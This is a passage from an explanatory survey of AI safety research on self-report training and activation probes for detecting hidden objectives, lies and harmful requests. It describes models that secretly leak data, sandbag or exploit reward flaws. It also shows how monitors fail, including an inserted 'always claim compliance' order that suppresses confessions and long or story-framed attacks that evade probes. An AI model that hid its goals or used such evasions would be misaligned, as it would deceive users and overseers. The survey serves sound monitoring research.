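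A small experiment supports the first half of this reply. The blogger abhishuoza trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on the word-count task and found that its confessions became more honest over 100 training steps. abhishuoza also asked untrained models to number every word before confessing. This removed most of the incorrect confessions, and larger models often did the count without being told. The smaller models apparently confessed incorrectly because they had not checked their work.

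The same experiment did not test deliberate cheating, because abhishuoza could not get a model of this size to discover the trick and use it knowingly. Instead, the prompt had to tell the model to write a number after each sentence. The confession reward also came from a program that counted the words, so the study does not show that confession training still works with a weak judge at this scale.

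Confessions stayed about as honest when the system instructions mentioned a reviewer who liked confident answers or warned that failures would count against a score. But when the instructions told the model always to claim full compliance, it honestly confessed to only about 3% of its failures. An operator who controls the system instructions can leave out such an order, but an attacker who can insert text into the model's context might need little more than that order to suppress honest confessions.

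Even a perfectly honest confession may miss some faults, because the model works through a list of instructions and a fault may not match any of them. Barak and colleagues suggest that the model's written reasoning is a better source for problems nobody thought to ask about. In their first comparison, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the reasoning, although the tests measured the influence of hints and biases more than wrongdoing. Confessions, however, can be used even when the model writes no reasoning.

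### Learning to confess from school questions

Li and colleagues introduced self-report fine-tuning (SRFT), which needs no judge or reinforcement learning. It relies on a surprising generalization, in which a model that learns to admit factual mistakes also becomes willing to admit secret goals.

The training data consist of 770 short conversations built from 385 school-level questions. In one, the user asks what cell death caused by injury is called. The model correctly answers "necrosis" and, when asked whether that was true, says yes. In the paired conversation, it answers "apoptosis" and then admits that this was false. Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on both the answers and the admissions, so the model also learned to give wrong answers half the time.

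They then gave the model tasks of 20 to 150 turns, with a hidden objective in its system instructions and orders to keep it secret. In one task the model planned a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outsider. In two others it tutored the user while trying to get their email address or pass on a suspicious link. The fourth was the airline-booking task described earlier. For each task they collected 20 runs with the hidden objective and 20 without, and questioned the model ten times about each run.

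They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A model that never admits anything has a recall of 0 and an F1 of 0. Precision of 99% and recall of 97% give an F1 of 0.98, which is the score SRFT achieved on the most direct question. The wording of the question made a large difference, as the scores for the two questions on each topic show:

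| Topic of the question | GPT-4.1 before SRFT | After SRFT |
|---|---|---|
| Having a hidden objective | 0.00 and 0.02 | 0.98 and 0.96 |
| Honesty and transparency | 0.03 and 0.13 | 0.84 and 0.84 |
| Compliance with its rules | 0.13 and 0.02 | 0.89 and 0.81 |
| Harm | 0.00 and 0.00 | 0.32 and 0.55 |

The weak results on harm are another case of a model confessing only to what it considers a violation. Booking expensive flights is not obviously harmful, so a model could honestly deny harm while admitting to a secret goal. Li and colleagues also suspect that earlier training makes models reluctant to call themselves harmful or unsafe. For both reasons, an auditor should ask what the model was trying to do before asking whether that was harmful.

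False admissions were rare, at 0–1% for the direct question. That figure comes from only 80 harmless runs across four tasks, with each run questioned repeatedly, so the rate on other kinds of work could be several times higher.

SRFT also helped recover what the objective was. Li and colleagues divided each objective into three details and counted a detail as recovered if it appeared in at least half of the ten interviews about a run. The trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, and the untrained one revealed none. The interviews worked best when they began with a multiple-choice question and then moved on to open ones. The results held up in three of the four tasks when the researchers gave the model a harmless cover story to use.

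### How strong the baselines were

A text monitor running on GPT-4.1 scored an F1 of 0 on three of the tasks and only slightly higher on the fourth. The monitor was at a disadvantage, because Li and colleagues chose tasks in which misbehaviour was hard for such a monitor to detect, and they did not show it the system instructions containing the hidden objective, which the questioned model could read. The comparison shows that self-reports can work where a text monitor fails, but not how often that happens.

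Another baseline was to write an admission for the model. Inserting an earlier admission into GPT-4.1's conversation recovered no details. Claude Sonnet 4 lets a user write the start of its reply, and when that start was an admission, the model's completion revealed every detail without any fine-tuning, although Claude had already disclosed up to 40% of them when simply asked. When Claude was given a cover story, however, it mentioned the story in nearly every interview, and the share of true details fell by 40–48% in three of the four tasks.

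### Honesty or disobedience?

SRFT might increase disclosure by making the model less obedient to system instructions rather than more honest. The hidden objective comes with an order to keep it secret, so a less obedient model would reveal more. Li and colleagues found that SRFT did weaken obedience: when system and user instructions conflicted, the model followed the system instructions in 61% of cases, down from 72%. They traced the drop to training the model to give false answers. When they trained only on the admissions, obedience recovered but most of the disclosure disappeared.

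Other experiments suggest that honesty also plays a part. Flipping 10% of the admissions, so that the model sometimes denied a mistake or confessed to a correct answer, reduced disclosure even though the false answers were still there. Another version used questions that GPT-4.1 consistently gets wrong. Training it to report the objective truth, against its own belief, removed most of the effect, and training it to report its belief restored much of it. Disobedience alone would not explain why the accuracy of the admissions matters. Li and colleagues conclude that weaker obedience probably contributes but is not the main cause. These results fit that conclusion, but only a test without a secrecy order could settle it.

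The false answers cause a more practical problem, an error rate that few companies would accept in a product. Li and colleagues found no significant drop in scores on three difficult tests of knowledge and reasoning. But a 2026 follow-up by Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested simple factual questions that GPT-4.1 normally answers correctly, and a model trained with the original method got 43% of them wrong.

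Chaurasia and colleagues tried to fix this by training GPT-4.1 on its own mistakes instead of wrong answers supplied from outside. The error rate was 11%, close to the untrained model's, but the honesty no longer transferred well. When system instructions told a model to defend a wrong answer and conceal the mistake, the version trained on outside errors confessed 48 percentage points more often after wrong answers than after right ones. For the version trained on its own errors, the gap was 5 points, no better than without training. They tested two explanations for the difference and found little support for either. They used one model and mostly one training run per version, so the size of the gap may not hold elsewhere.

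A company can avoid the problem by leaving its deployed model unchanged and using an SRFT copy to answer questions about the transcripts. Li and colleagues obtained an F1 of 0.90 on the direct question with this arrangement, compared with 0.98 without it. The copy also recovered fewer details, and cover stories now misled it.

This result also bears on whether a model has information about its own work that is missing from the transcript. Barak and colleagues argue that a confessing model may benefit from access to its internal state from when it did the work, but they leave the question open. The SRFT copy had not done the work, but it detected most hidden objectives by reading the transcript, which included the secret instructions. On these tasks, at least, most of the detection seems to come from access to the instructions and a tendency to report them.

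### Honesty fine-tuning

Li and colleagues tested goals given in a prompt. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, also tested lies that developers had trained into a model. They define a lie as a statement the model believes to be false. Their five settings were based on Anthropic's Claude models. In one, Claude gave wrong answers to people who seemed to want to cause harm. In others, researchers had trained the model to hide its mathematical ability unless it saw a password, to deny following an encrypted instruction, or to conceal a goal of exploiting flaws in its reward system.

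The best training method tested used made-up system instructions that told the model to deceive people, such as orders for a car-repair adviser to play down serious faults. In half of the data, the model admitted to such instructions when asked about its goals, and in the other half it admitted to a misleading answer it had just given. None of the data came from the five test settings.

Training raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. Fine-tuning on unrelated data had a smaller effect, so the models did not improve only by forgetting how to lie. Progress was slowest on the concealed goal, where honesty reached 36% with training and only 10% with prompting alone. This setting is closest to the main worry about self-reports, and 36% is well below the near-perfect scores for goals given in a prompt. The two figures measure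 different things, but the contrast supports Li and colleagues' warning about goals acquired in training.

An auditor who can verify a confession may not need the training. With an honesty prompt and four tries, the original model gave at least one honest reply on the concealed goal about as often as the best trained version did in one try.

Asking a model to classify its past statements as true or false worked better than asking it to be honest in the first place. This gave an average AUROC of 0.82 without honesty training and 0.88 with honesty training and a suitable prompt. The models trained to lie had apparently not learned to defend their lies in a new context. A later study, *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), suggests that training adds little here. Its trained detectors barely beat prompted ones on unfamiliar cases, and larger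 prompted models often beat both.

All of these scores depend on the researchers knowing what the model believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving) shows that models trained to lie often do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they assert. A model that fails to confess may therefore have no hidden truth to reveal. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the same doubt about the password-locked model and the concealed goal.

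Wang and colleagues also tried confining honesty to a separate persona, but found this no better than making the whole model more honest. Split Personality Training, in which a separate adapter reviews the finished answer, has had more success with a similar idea. Dietz and colleagues report that it was 96% accurate on a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit fictional flaws in its reward system and to hide this. When they switched on the adapter in an empty conversation and asked the model about itself, it often listed the specific tricks it had learned, although the adapter's training had never included such a request.

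### When the report comes, and who has to ask

The methods differ in what they change about the model and how much they require of the operator. The last row shows the method from the previous section for comparison.

| Method | What training changes | When the report comes | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confessions | A separate report, rewarded for accuracy | After each answer | Send a fixed request |
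| SRFT | Admission of factual mistakes, with more mistakes as a side effect | After the task, in an interview | Choose the questions and their order |
| Honesty fine-tuning | Honest replies about instructions and earlier lies | Whenever a question calls for it | Ask about the suspected lie or goal |
| Split Personality Training | An adapter that reviews the answer | After each answer | Switch on the adapter |
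| `report_scheming()` | A tool call during covert misbehaviour | During the run | Watch for the call |

Software can send the same request after every answer, so having to ask is not much of an obstacle, though this adds text to each exchange. Choosing the question is harder to automate. A confession request covers every instruction at once, but SRFT's scores fell from 0.98 to 0.32 when the interviewer asked about harm instead of hidden objectives.

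When the model is questioned matters more for agents than for chatbots. A company can hold back a chatbot's answer until it has read the confession, but an agent may already have sent an email by then, unless the software pauses the agent to question it before each risky action.

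## Building a probe and measuring what it detects

A probe computes its score from the model's activations while the model works, without asking it a question or waiting for a report. The score can therefore be ready before an agent takes a risky action. Most of the developers' effort comes earlier, when they decide what the probe should detect and collect examples of it, along with harmless examples that resemble it.

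### From labelled text to a score

The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect texts and label each one, for instance as harmful or harmless.
2. Run the texts through the model.
3. Record the activations at a chosen layer.
4. Fit a classifier that separates the two groups.
5. Combine the scores of the individual tokens into one score for the text.
6. Set a threshold.

Labels can come from people or from another model. Cybersecurity experts labelled the short attack prompts that Kramár and colleagues used for the Gemini probes. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write and label their training texts. A probe can only learn the labeller's idea of the target. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may have learned GPT-4o's notion of "high-stakes" rather than a broader one, although people who labelled some of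 the texts mostly agreed with GPT-4o.

The standard classifier is logistic regression. It multiplies each number in an activation vector x by a learned weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant b:

s = w · x + b.

The score s can be any number. To turn it into an estimated probability that the text is harmful, the classifier computes

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ),

so a score of 0 means a probability of one half. Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that make the average loss as small as possible, where the loss is −log p for a harmful example and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one.

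In the toy model of width 2 described earlier, a harmful request had the activation (3, 1) and a harmless one had (−2, 1). With w = (1, −0.5) and b = −1, the harmful request scores 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of about 82% that it is harmful. The harmless request scores −2 − 0.5 − 1 = −3.5, or about 3%. A real probe does the same sum with more numbers. Llama-3.3-70B has a width of 8,192, so a logistic probe for it has 8,192 weights and a constant, compared with the model's 70 billion parameters.

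A weighted sum cannot capture every pattern, so some developers put a small neural network in front of it. The network in the Gemini probes has two layers of width 100.

### Combining the scores of many tokens

A probe can score every token, but the operator needs one decision. Suppose the text has n tokens with scores s₁ to sₙ. Researchers call the step that combines them pooling, and there are several ways to do it:

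| Method | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Mean pooling | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n |
| Exponential moving average | The largest eⱼ, where eⱼ = αsⱼ + (1 − α)eⱼ₋₁ and e₀ = 0 |
| Attention pooling | a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ, where vⱼ = v · xⱼ and aⱼ = exp(q · xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · xₖ) |
| Maximum of rolling means | The largest average score of any T neighbouring tokens |

The exponential moving average is a running average in which recent tokens count more. With α = 0.5, the value used for Gemini, each token counts half as much as the one after it. An attention probe learns weights q, which determine how much a token counts, and weights v, which determine its score. Developers can also use several pairs of q and v, called heads, and add up their results.

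These choices matter most when a harmful passage is a small part of a long text. Suppose 20 harmful tokens score 4 each, harmless tokens score −2 each, and the monitor raises an alarm when the combined score is above 0. The harmful passage comes with 20 harmless tokens in a short prompt and 9,980 in a long one, perhaps with pasted code. For attention pooling, suppose q · x is 3 for the harmful tokens and 0 for the rest, so each harmful token counts about 20 times as much as a harmless one (e³ ≈ 20).

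| Method | Score of the 40-token prompt | Score of the 10,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 1.0 | −1.99 |
| Attention pooling | 3.7 | −1.8 |
| Exponential moving average | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Maximum of rolling means (T = 10) | 4.0 | 4.0 |

All four methods catch the short prompt. In the long one, the mean is (20 × 4 − 9,980 × 2) / 10,000 = −1.988, almost the same as the −2 for an entirely harmless text. Attention has the same problem, but at greater lengths. Each harmful token still counts 20 times as much as a harmless one, but there are so few of them that they have only 3.9% of the total weight. Length doesn't affect the two methods that take a maximum.

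Taking a maximum gives a long harmless text many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose one harmless token scores 6 because it is a word like "exploit", and all its neighbours score −2. The moving average jumps to 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2 and raises an alarm. The average over any ten tokens that include that token is (6 − 18) / 10 = −1.2, which is too low to raise one. With a rolling window, an isolated alarming word therefore doesn't raise an alarm, but a harmful passage that fills the window still does.

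Kramár and colleagues combined the last two ideas in the table of methods. Their main probe computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages. They call it the selected probe because they chose it for their further experiments.

### Choosing a layer and a starting point

Probes often use a layer near the middle of the model. McKenzie and colleagues compared the layers of Llama-3.3-70B by cross-validation. They fitted a probe on four fifths of the training data, scored it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until each fifth had been used for scoring. Accuracy rose until layer 30 of 80 and then slowly declined. They used layer 31, which they had picked in an earlier round of the same test.

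The exact layer may not matter much. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, selected the best layer separately for each of eight overlapping training sets. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the best layer ranged from 12 to 23.

Fitting also starts from random values, set by a number called a seed. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest error on a validation set, which consists of separate examples reserved for such choices. For the typical type of probe, this lowered the final test error by only 0.3 percentage points compared with the median seed. Replacing a linear probe that uses mean pooling with the best design lowered it by almost 4 points, so trying different designs before different seeds is a better use of a developer's limited time.

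Some of the discarded seeds did much better on the final test than the one that was kept. Choosing a seed by its score on that test would have been a mistake, because the test would then no longer have measured how the probe does on unfamiliar data.

### Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattacks

The Gemini probes check whether a prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash asks for help with a cyberattack. Kramár and colleagues chose this target partly because it is difficult. People defending computer systems ask many of the same questions as people attacking them, and both groups' questions resemble ordinary programming requests.

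Their training data consisted mainly of 1,928 short attacks and 1,206 ordinary requests, with only 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, and they also made the sets contain different kinds of prompts. For example, none of the ordinary requests in the validation set were about coding, but all of those in the test set were.

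The test also included kinds of input missing from the other two sets. Some prompts were very long, and the harmless ones among them averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code. Others were attacks combined with known jailbreaks. For a third group, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, and the researchers counted a rewritten attack only if it still drew a harmful answer.

To set the threshold, they combined the error rates on the different kinds of input into a weighted average:

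weighted error = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Here eᵢ is the error rate on one kind of input. The weight wᵢ is 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary requests therefore counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. False alarms on ordinary requests are weighted so heavily because attacks are very rare in real traffic.

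The following results compare the selected probe with a simple linear probe and with two Gemini models that received a prompt asking them to classify the text:

| | Linear probe with mean pooling | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless inputs flagged** | | | | |
| Short ordinary requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Long ordinary requests | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
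| Short security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% | 25.50% |
| Security conversations | 8.20% | 11.48% | 19.67% | 14.75% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% | 11.37% |
| Long attacks | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% | 55.41% |
| Attacks over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% | 27.41% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% | 10.64% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% | 41.76% |
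| **Weighted error** | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% | 3.71% |

The dilution in the worked example also occurs on a real model when the attacks are long. Mean pooling missed 99.13% of the long attacks, an ordinary attention probe missed 87.88%, and the selected probe missed 3.03%. None of the three was trained on long texts. The sample was fairly small. Kramár and colleagues had 436 long attacks left after removing those that reused requests from the training data, so the 3.03% represents at most about 13 missed attacks.

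Other probes that take a maximum missed few long attacks but raised many false alarms. The exponential moving average missed 1.73% of long attacks, but it flagged 13.55% of the long ordinary requests and 75.41% of the harmless security conversations. Its weighted error was 8.63%, worse than that of mean pooling. A design in which each of 20 heads picks its highest-scoring token missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of long ordinary requests.

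Developers can also solve the problem by training on long texts. An attention probe trained this way missed 1.34% of long attacks and had a weighted error of 2.38%, slightly lower than the selected probe's, but training it took far more compute. A third option is an automated search. Kramár and colleagues gave an attention probe to AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. After about 2,500 attempts, it produced a design that also relies on maximums and had a weighted error of 2.53%, which was not statistically significantly different from the selected probe's.

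In the detailed results, one variant of the selected probe has a weighted error of 2.50%, which is worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.04%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%) and better only than Flash-Lite. This conflicts with the paper's main text, according to which the variant outperforms every language model tested. The uncertainty is wide enough that small differences mean little. Applying the printed weights to the individual error rates gives higher totals than those reported, but the order of the classifiers in the table stays the same.

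A different weighting can reverse the order. In an earlier version of the analysis, which gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5, the selected probe had a weighted error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. But at the threshold used, the probe missed 70% of the attacks rewritten as stories and 39% of those spread over several turns. Kramár and colleagues raised the weight because so many attacks were getting through. Whether the probe or the language model is better therefore depends on how many missed attacks an operator will accept to avoid a false alarm.

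In the earlier example of 1,000,000 requests, the selected probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks if all of them were short and direct. It would also flag about 7,000 harmless requests. Only about one alarm in 78 would be real, so the probe would need a second monitor to check the requests it flags.

### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues built a probe with a broader target, conversations in which the model's answer could have serious real-world consequences. A request for medical or investment advice would count, even if no one intends harm. An operator could use such a probe to decide which conversations to examine more closely.

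GPT-4o generated high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then wrote messages to fit them, varying the language, length and tone. McKenzie and colleagues discarded messages whose stakes were ambiguous. They then tested the probes on six existing datasets, including medical notes, posts about mental health and conversations in which a model uses tools. Half of the examples in each test were high-stakes.

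The probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 on these unfamiliar datasets, about the same as prompted or fine-tuned language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language model caught only 55%. The probes beat nearly all the language models on a collection of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers but lost to nearly all of them on the mental health posts, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

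Mean pooling, attention pooling and a related method that gives more weight to high-scoring tokens all worked well here, while taking the maximum worked less well. The reverse was true for long cyberattacks, probably because a single passage can make a prompt an attack, whereas the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it. In one dataset of conversations between doctors and patients, the maximum did nearly as well as the other methods, perhaps because a few specific words reveal the stakes. A developer therefore needs to know how the target appears in the text before choosing a pooling method.

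Adding as few as 32 labelled conversations from the setting where the probe will run also improved the results, and with more of them the probes outperformed the best prompted language model. The invented examples remained useful even when 256 real ones were available.

### Deception

Deception is harder to label than a request for a cyberattack, because the label depends on what the model believes. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, fitted several kinds of probe to Llama-3.3-70B. They tested whether the probes could recognize deception in situations unlike those in the training data, such as when the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in this study, logistic regression was best at separating deceptive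 replies from conversations unrelated to deception, and performance was similar for separating deceptive replies from honest ones. The comparison with honest replies is more important, since unrelated conversations also differ in topic and vocabulary.

Probe accuracy seems to depend on the model's size. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) fitted linear probes to models that argued for plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but they were 70–80% accurate on models with more than 7 billion and more than 90% accurate on reasoning versions of those larger models.

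Boxo and colleagues also fitted a probe, removed its direction from the activations, fitted a new probe to what remained, and repeated this. Depending on the model, they found between 20 and nearly 100 directions that separated deceptive from honest arguments. A single probe may therefore rely on only one of many features that accompany deception in its training data, and another dataset may lack that feature.

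A probe with a good AUROC can still be a poor monitor. *AgentDecept* (2026) fitted probes for three kinds of deceptive behaviour by agents: falsification, concealment and equivocation. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979, higher than the average for the high-stakes probes. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught only 18.9%.

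The false-positive rate in *AgentDecept* is also per turn, and false alarms add up over a run, as they do with `report_scheming()`. An operator who reviews whole runs would therefore need a much stricter threshold, which would lower recall further.

In this experiment, the researchers replayed the Gemini agents' runs through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and fitted the probe to that model's activations at layer 27. This makes it possible to use probes on agents whose internals are inaccessible. But the probe could only detect what another model can work out from the record of the run, not anything the deceiving agent knew but left out of it.

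*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies lies that researchers did not plant, which are false answers by Chinese models about topics such as Tiananmen Square and Falun Gong. A probe on Qwen3-32B flagged 86% of the untruthful answers but also 43% of the truthful ones. A probe on the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B flagged 69% of the untruthful answers and 3% of the truthful ones. The first probe looks better if only the rates for untruthful answers are compared, but it flags so many truthful answers that it is close to useless as a monitor.

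### Do probes detect harm or alarming words?

Harmful and harmless examples usually differ in wording as well as in meaning. A probe might therefore score well by recognizing words such as "bomb", then fail when an attacker avoids them or a harmless user uses them. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that most probes for harmful requests do this.

Researchers trained probes to separate harmful questions from ordinary instructions, using public datasets and models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the same datasets, but recognized only 0% to 43% of harmful requests from two collections not used in training. One probe for Llama-3.1-70B was 99.4% accurate on the familiar datasets but recognized fewer than 1% of harmful requests from outside them.

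Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something innocent and leave the rest alone, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8–37% of these harmless requests and flagged the rest as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the same requests in a different style, the probes classified 83–100% of them correctly. They had apparently learned the style of the harmful datasets, such as starting requests with "How to". The probes also flagged 40–80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

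Changing the layer or the type of classifier made little difference to the probes' failure on unfamiliar data. The models could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but the probes had not learned to use that distinction. When the researchers asked three of the models whether a request was safe, the models answered correctly at least 96% of the time on both harmful and harmless datasets.

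Wang and colleagues also found that a simple classifier based on word counts did nearly as well as the probes on familiar datasets. But both scored close to 100%, so these datasets are too easy to show whether the two methods rely on the same information. The rewritten requests are much better evidence because they separate style from meaning.

However, they do not show that a probe must learn style. In the training data, nearly every text in one dataset was harmful and every text in the other was harmless, so a probe could do as well by recognizing the dataset as by the harder task of recognizing harm. Other developers have tried to remove this shortcut. McKenzie and colleagues used a word-based classifier to find and discard training messages whose labels could be guessed from certain words. Kramár and colleagues included harmless security questions, such as a request to explain how a famous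 data breach happened.

Tsatsos tested the objection with XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. For example, the question about killing a Python process has an unsafe counterpart about killing a person. He trained probes on seven groups of such prompts and tested them on an eighth, so that the probes had not seen the contrast they were tested on. On four base models, the probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931. The best classifier that used only the characters or words of the prompt reached 0.728.

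This is good evidence that a probe can learn more than vocabulary when its training data require it to. The probes' advantage over the text classifier was smaller on OR-Bench, a second set of prompts by other authors, where the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840 and the classifier scored 0.640. For one of the four models, the difference could have been due to chance.

At their default threshold, where the estimated probability of harm is one half, the probes flagged these shares of the second set:

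| Type of prompt | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Harmful | 59–81% |
| Harmless but alarming | 29–42% |
| Ordinary instructions | 0–3% |

The first two rows would be about the same if the probes detected only alarming words, and the last two would be about the same if they detected only harm. The results fall in between, and Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. He also found that thresholds did not carry over between datasets. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19–34% of the harmful ones in the second set.

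His text classifier was a weak baseline because it counted words and word fragments but ignored how they fit together. A probe that outperforms it has learned something about meaning, but a language model that reads the same prompt might learn just as much. When a user types a request, the text contains all the information about that request, so a probe's advantage is more likely to be its low cost than access to hidden information.

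The Gemini results show a similar pattern. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of short ordinary requests and 6.71% of short harmless security questions, so the subject alone made a false alarm about ten times as likely. But the probe also flagged more than 91% of short attacks, and a probe that detected only security vocabulary would have had to flag most of the harmless security questions to catch that many. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged twice as many of the harmless security questions as the probe did, so this kind of false alarm is not unique to probes.

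A single word can mislead even a carefully trained probe. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe classified a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes until they deleted the word "emergency". Putting a request for a holiday itinerary before a request for help with harassing people lowered the probe's score. To build a probe that detects leaks like the one in the price-list example, a developer would therefore need to train it on many runs in which an agent handles confidential files properly. A probe trained only on leaks and ordinary office work might learn to raise an alarm whenever an agent opens a price list.

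## What each monitor misses, and direct comparisons

A monitor's average accuracy may not show whether it would catch the price-list leak. Self-reporting catches the leak only if the agent recognizes that it did something wrong and then discloses it. For a probe to catch it, the activations must carry the relevant property in a form the classifier can read, and the leak must resemble the examples in the training data.

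### What a self-report depends on

The chance that a self-report catches a given piece of misbehaviour is

P(recognizes it) × P(discloses it | recognizes it).

An agent can have a recall of 50% because it recognizes only half of its leaks and discloses all of those, or because it recognizes every leak but discloses only half. Self-report training mainly teaches disclosure, so it could help much more in the second case.

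A model may sometimes be unable to notice what influenced its answer. In one test by Hopkins and colleagues, models chose a wrong answer because it had a star next to it, then justified the choice using the question's content, without mentioning the star. The researchers suggest that the part of the computation that writes the explanation may have no access to the reason for the choice. If so, training cannot teach the model to report that reason. They did not test this directly, but their models detected lies better when asked whether "the AI" in a transcript had lied, which requires no introspection, than when asked about themselves.

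Models' descriptions of their own habits are also unreliable. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models how they typically behave in everyday agent tasks and found that their answers only partly matched what they did. Auditors therefore shouldn't rely on a model's description of its tendencies instead of checking its runs.

Trained self-reports also depend on familiar examples, a complaint usually made about probes. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70–0.75 on other types. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) gives a more extreme example, using an existing kind of adapter that makes a model describe behaviours it picked up in fine-tuning. Two of the planted behaviours were switching to French and inserting French into answers.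 The adapter's reports always identified one and never the other.

### What a probe depends on

Cooney and colleagues tested how well probes work on unfamiliar lies. They trained 13 models to conceal a behaviour, such as assuming that the user is female while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. They compared these models' lies with lies that ordinary models told when prompted to lie.

One of their probes averages its score over the model's reply, as in Goldowsky-Dill et al. (2025). For the other, the did-you-lie probe, the researchers ask the model whether it lied and then read the activations at its yes-or-no answer. The training data for this probe included cases where models lied and then denied it, so the probe can detect a lie even when the answer is "no". For both probes, the researchers set the threshold to flag 1% of replies to ordinary requests. They report balanced accuracy,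 the average of recall and the share of honest replies that pass, so 0.5 is chance.

| | Prompted lies: balanced accuracy | Prompted lies: AUROC | Trained-in lies: balanced accuracy | Trained-in lies: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Cooney and colleagues fitted new probes for each of the 13 models, so a change in the models' internal coordinates can't explain the drop. The probe on the reply also did badly when a prompt told ordinary models to conceal the user's gender, which suggests that it had not learned to detect this kind of lie. But the did-you-lie probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 in that test, so the training itself probably made the lies harder for that probe to detect.

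The two probes rank trained-in lies equally well but perform very differently at their thresholds. If both had flagged exactly 1% of the honest replies, their balanced accuracies would mean that the probe on the reply caught about 5% of these lies and the did-you-lie probe caught about 31%.

Mistakes in setting thresholds can inflate published results. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a recall of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole replies. Correcting this lowered recall to 73.2%.

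### Four cases

The following invented cases involve the same agent, with access to the employee's email and the company's files.

| Case | What happens | Self-report | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing leak | The agent hides the price list in "march_v2.pdf" and sends it | Good chance, after training | Good chance, if trained on similar leaks |
| Honest mistake | The agent confuses two files and attaches the price list | Poor chance | Possible, but not with a deception probe |
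| Acceptable shortcut | The agent sends the price list because it thinks the supplier will need it | Depends on the question | Possible, but not with a deception probe |
| Harmful user request | The employee asks the agent to write malware | Not what most of this training is for | The most common use of probes |

Self-reports are best suited to the knowing leak, because the agent already recognizes what it is doing and training only has to make it disclose this. A deception probe also suits this case, at least in principle. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), probes detected a knowingly deceptive model 96–100% of the time, but Cooney and colleagues' results suggest that probes may not do this well everywhere. The agent's closing message also leaves out the leak without saying anything false, since the schedule is on its way, so a probe trained on false statements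 may not react to it.

In the honest-mistake case, the agent has nothing to confess and is not deceiving anyone. An operator could still ask it to reopen each attachment and describe the contents, which would make the self-report a second check of the work. A probe for confidential material might also raise an alarm if the activations still carry information about the file's contents when the agent attaches it.

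An agent that considers its shortcut acceptable still knows exactly what it sent. It can honestly say no when the operator asks whether it did anything harmful, as the model Li and colleagues trained may have done, but it may well answer correctly if asked what it attached.

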